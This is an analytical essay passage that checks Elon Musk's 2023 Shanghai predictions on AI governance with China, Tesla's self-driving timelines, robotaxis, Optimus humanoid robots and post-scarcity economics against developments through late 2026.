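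Xi came closest to Musk's warning in July 2026, when he spoke at WAIC in person for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati says the speech contains his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, but that it is unclear whether he shares the worries of AI safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu links the change of tone to Chinese models catching up with American ones, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the most general models. Kendra Schaefer sees the new cooperation organisation, by then established in Shanghai, as an attempt to compete with the United States over governance and to spread Chinese technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, a guest speaker at the conference, was more favourable, calling the 2023 initiative a "very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" (Guterres 2026, *Technology that will shape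 the future of humanity*). Self-interest did bring China in, as Musk had predicted, but the pursuit of influence and markets seems to have mattered at least as much as fear of a superintelligence.

The American and Chinese governments also discussed AI directly that autumn. They agreed in September on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). These discussions bear out Musk's claim that China would talk, but neither side has announced a limit on developing AGI.

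Musk had meanwhile begun developing AGI himself. He announced his company xAI on 12 July 2023, the day of his conversation with Khanna and Gallagher and less than four months after signing the letter calling for a pause. He told the two men he would "press pause" on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to "grow an AI in a good way". Pastis notes that xAI took on as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and hired researchers from Google's DeepMind and Microsoft.

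Musk could consistently want a rule for everyone while refusing to stop alone, but his founding of xAI gives reason to doubt his hopes about China. He was as convinced of the danger as anyone, yet he joined the AI race because he expected the others to continue. Chinese leaders who took his warning seriously could have reasoned the same way.

In September 2026 Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). SpaceX had bought xAI that February, so a general slowdown would have applied to Musk's own company. It would also have put him at far less of a disadvantage than the pause he had declined to make alone in 2023, since his rivals would have had to slow down too.

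## The forecasts about self-driving cars and robots

Only one of Musk's Shanghai predictions had a deadline. He said Tesla was very close to "full self-driving without human supervision" and would reach "maybe what you would call level four or five" later in 2023, according to TechNode. He called this "only speculation" and admitted that his earlier forecasts had failed, but felt that Tesla was closer than ever. According to 常喜, his evidence was that Tesla was already testing the system on American roads and that people rarely had to intervene. But any project that has made any progress is closer than ever to its goal, so Musk's claim gave his listeners little idea of how far Tesla still had to go.

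### What "level 4 or 5" means

The levels come from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International. It classifies systems by who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system works.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over in difficulty | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, supervising a system that steers and controls speed | The human, at any moment | Limited conditions |
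| 3 | The system | The human, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a human could drive |

Some press explanations of the levels were wrong. Neo_english wrote that at level 5 the supplier or carmaker is responsible for accidents, but the standard does not assign legal liability. Qu and Cao took level 4 or 5 to mean that people can take their hands off the wheel, which some level 2 systems also allow.

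"Level 4 or 5" is a vague target because the two levels are far apart. A shuttle that drives itself along one route is level 4, and so are the taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, which had been carrying passengers without a driver since 2020. Nobody has built a level 5 car. In the reports, Musk also doesn't say whether he meant a company fleet or customers' own cars, or whether finished software would count before a regulator had approved it. He probably meant customers' cars, since he then talked about how long an ordinary car stays parked.

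Musk had made a similar forecast at the 2020 conference, when he expected to have "the basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year". According to the World Robot Conference transcript, he also explained why this might not be enough. He said no fundamental challenges remained, only a "long tail" of odd situations, and described safety as a "march of 9s", from 99.99% to 99.99999%. Suppose a car meets one situation per mile that it could get dangerously wrong. At 99.99% it fails every 10,000 miles, or more than once a year for a typical American driver. At 99.99999% it fails every 10 million miles. A car can therefore have the "basic functionality" and rarely need help, but still fail about a thousand times too often to drive alone.

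He was also "absolutely confident" in 2020 that the hardware already in Teslas would be enough for level 5. That looks doubtful now. Cars with HW3, Tesla's computer at the time, cannot currently receive even the level 2 system that Tesla released in China in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026).

### Where Tesla's driverless cars run

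The 2023 forecast failed. At the end of that year, Full Self-Driving, the package Tesla sold to customers, was still a level 2 system that needed an attentive driver. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla started its taxi service only in June 2025, with 10 to 12 supervised cars. In September 2025, the taxis in Austin still had a human operator on board. The Chinese business outlet Caiwen notes that Tesla's safety report on its driverless service covers the period from 22 January 2026, which suggests that rides without a supervisor began about two years after Musk's deadline.

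By late 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service covered Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Tampa, Orlando and Miami in Florida. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, explains that these two states present fewer regulatory obstacles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still have supervising drivers because of California's rules. But by June 2026, after robotaxis had blocked emergency crews, even Texas had announced that it would require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

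In most of the eight cities, Tesla uses ordinary Model Y cars. In September, it also launched the Cybercab in Austin, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) points out that passengers therefore cannot take control in an emergency. Staff move stuck cars remotely.

Tesla's Robotaxi is a level 4 service, but a small one. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove 558,000 miles with no monitor aboard in its best week up to mid-October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. Musk had based his claim that the race "was never a real contest" on one week in Austin.

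Tesla reports that its driverless taxis caused no injuries between January and October. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how safe they are. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would average only about a tenth of a death over the 10 million miles Tesla says its taxis have covered. Tesla's figures for customers' cars are harder to interpret because they measure the software and a supervising human together. Reuters has reported that Tesla exaggerated the safety statistics for that system, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

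If level 4 driving in a few cities counts, Musk's forecast came true about two years late. If he meant customers' cars, it has still not come true, since the package for them is now officially called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Cailianshe's record of the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he was "99%" confident that the unsupervised version would be able to run worldwide in 2027, subject to government approval.

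### China

Less of the technology has been available in China, where the conference was held. Until December 2026, Tesla's assisted driving there was largely limited to highways. Tesla released a version for city streets in February 2025 but soon suspended it pending approval. On 4 December 2026 it began releasing an upgrade that can handle intersections, roundabouts and lane changes under a driver's supervision. The upgrade is a level 2 system under the Chinese national standard, and the driver must take over at highway toll stations. At the regulators' request, Tesla calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving".

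Musk's dates for China slipped as well. Zhitong Caijing, a Chinese financial news service, lists several. In 2024 he expected approval by the end of that year. In November 2025 he expected full approval in February or March 2026, and in January 2026 he said February. In April Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, hoped for the third quarter. Tesla finally got what a company representative in China called "partial approval". The day before the release, Musk had said he hoped for fuller approval that month.

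Regulators caused part of this delay, so it is weaker evidence against Musk's technical judgement than the missed deadline in America. But Musk himself had told the Shanghai audience in 2020 that regulators would want a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver, perhaps several times safer. A forecast of when people could use the technology should have allowed for that.

### The licensing offer and the parked car

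No carmaker seems to have accepted Musk's offer to license the system. In November 2025 he complained on X that he had offered it to other companies and they did not want it. Chinese carmakers had good reason to refuse, because they would have been paying for a system that Tesla itself could not fully release in China for another three years. Meanwhile, BYD and the brands that work with Huawei put their own city-driving systems into a range of models. The heads of Xpeng and the software company Momenta have praised Tesla's technology but welcomed it as competition, according to AsiaOne. Licensing also has little place in Musk's current plans. He told shareholders that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab about 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything else.

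With the offer came the promise of cars that spend far more of the week in use. On neo_english's figures, 10 to 20 hours now out of a possible 168, the most that self-driving could add is

168 / 20 ≈ 8-fold, up to 168 / 10 ≈ 17-fold

No car could reach this, because cars need charging, cleaning and repairs. Most people also want to travel at the same hours, so a fleet large enough for the morning rush has cars to spare at noon and many more at three in the morning. A car that charges overnight, is available for 18 hours a day, and has a passenger for half of that time would carry passengers for 63 hours a week. That is close to the 50 to 60 hours that Musk gave, according to Zhou, and Musk's fivefold gain seems about right for a busy taxi.

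Tesla's own taxis probably do less. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour, 558,000 miles takes 27,900 hours to drive. A crowd-sourced tracker counted about 1,300 cars in early December, which works out to about 21 hours per car. The fleet was probably smaller in October, and some of the counted cars were supervised ones in California, but even half as many cars would average about 43 hours each, including trips without a passenger.

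Using a car five times as much each week would also not increase its lifetime use fivefold, because it would wear out faster. A car that now covers 14,000 miles a year would cover 70,000, and if it lasted 200,000 miles, it would wear out in about three years instead of fourteen. Cities would need fewer cars and parking spaces at any one time, but factories would have to replace the cars much sooner.

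None of this has begun for private owners. Musk wants them to be able to add their cars to a Tesla fleet and withdraw them at will, but he has given no starting date. According to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk warned that "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars.

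### More robots than people

Musk's prediction that robots may outnumber people is almost impossible to test, because none of the accounts gives a date. Prakash (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people* that he had told investors much the same that March, though about humanoid robots in particular. In the Shanghai address he said only "robots". If that includes vacuum cleaners and warehouse carts, the prediction is much easier to fulfil.

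Humanoid robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, while IDC estimates about 18,000. Even the higher figure amounts to about one new robot for every 450,000 people. There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but a tenfold rise would still mean one new robot for every 45,000 people.

Musk was more specific about Optimus around the time of the address. Li Biao reports in *LLMs bring new hope and question to humanoid robots* that Musk hoped to begin mass production in as little as three years, and to sell a million robots a year at about $20,000 each. The hoped-for production date was not far off. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), by December 2026 Tesla had started making Optimus on a large production line in Fremont, California, with a target capacity of a million a year, and was building a bigger factory in Austin.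 But Musk now expects production at scale only around the last quarter of 2027, and National Business Daily reports that deliveries to outside customers should start at about the same time. Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus and does not seem to have published how many it has built.

Even a million robots a year would be far too few for everyone to have one. If a robot lasts L years and factories make P of them a year, the number in existence levels off at P × L. With a life of ten years, the Fremont line at full capacity could sustain 10 million robots, or one for every 820 people. One robot per person would take 820 million a year, about nine times the number of motor vehicles the world makes. Fast growth could close this gap. If output began at a million a year and doubled every year, factories would have made about 8.2 billion robots after 13 years, half of them in the last year. The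 prediction is not absurd, but it depends on years of rapid growth that have yet to begin.

Musk's account of the obstacles has moved closer to that of the sceptics. In 2023 the head of an AI model company told Li Biao at the conference that most of the bottlenecks were in hardware such as sensors and controllers, and that better algorithms could only partly overcome them. In December 2026 Musk told shareholders that demonstration robots were relatively easy to make, but that it was much harder to make one that worked reliably for long periods without engineers looking after it. He said the hands were a particular problem because, unlike human hands, they do not heal.

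### Abundance for whom?

Some things, such as land in central Shanghai, would stay scarce even in Musk's "post-scarcity" era, when "whatever one desires will be instantly obtainable" in Wang's version. The main doubt, though, is how people would pay. Most people get their share of what the economy produces by selling their work, and robots that made goods plentiful would also make much of that work worthless. The owners of the robots could then have plenty while others had no income.

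Feng Ji, the producer of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, started a debate about this in China in November 2026. He feared that once companies could buy mental work directly, in the form of AI models and computing power, ordinary people would lose their main way to share in growth. He proposed paying everyone an equal public dividend from the extra wealth that AI creates, as joint heirs of civilisation.

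Musk's answer to job losses is "universal high income". He told shareholders that an Uber driver could manage a fleet of self-driving cars, and that a builder could lead a team of Optimus robots. But if one driver manages ten cars, the other nine drivers need different work unless people take ten times as many rides. He made a better argument at the 2020 conference, where he said there was no fixed number of jobs. Farming once employed 90% of people and now employs 2% or 3%, and the people no longer needed on farms found other work. They could do so because there were still many things that machines could not do. That argument would not help much if robots could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, as his age of abundance seems to require.

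High income for all is possible if governments tax the owners or give everyone a stake, but the accounts of the 2023 address don't mention Musk proposing either. When Tesla made "sustainable abundance" its official goal in 2025, he acknowledged that the plan lacked specifics, according to Axios' *Musk: 80% of Tesla value will be Optimus robots*.

### What the record implies for his warning about AGI

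Musk's dates for self-driving cars have consistently been too optimistic, which also helped Tesla sell an unfinished product. This record is a good reason to distrust his other forecasts, including his estimate that superintelligence was five or six years away.

Musk warned in Shanghai that there was "some chance" of a bad future but, unlike in his forecasts about self-driving taxis, he gave no date. The risk depends on whether people could control a machine smarter than all of them, and his missed deadlines for taxis are not evidence about that. If AGI came later than he expected, regulators would have more time to prepare, but the danger he described would be the same when it arrived.

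Tesla's cars are not a good guide to how fast other kinds of AI improve. A car must handle very rare situations before anyone can safely stop supervising it, whereas a language model can be useful and spread quickly while still making frequent mistakes.
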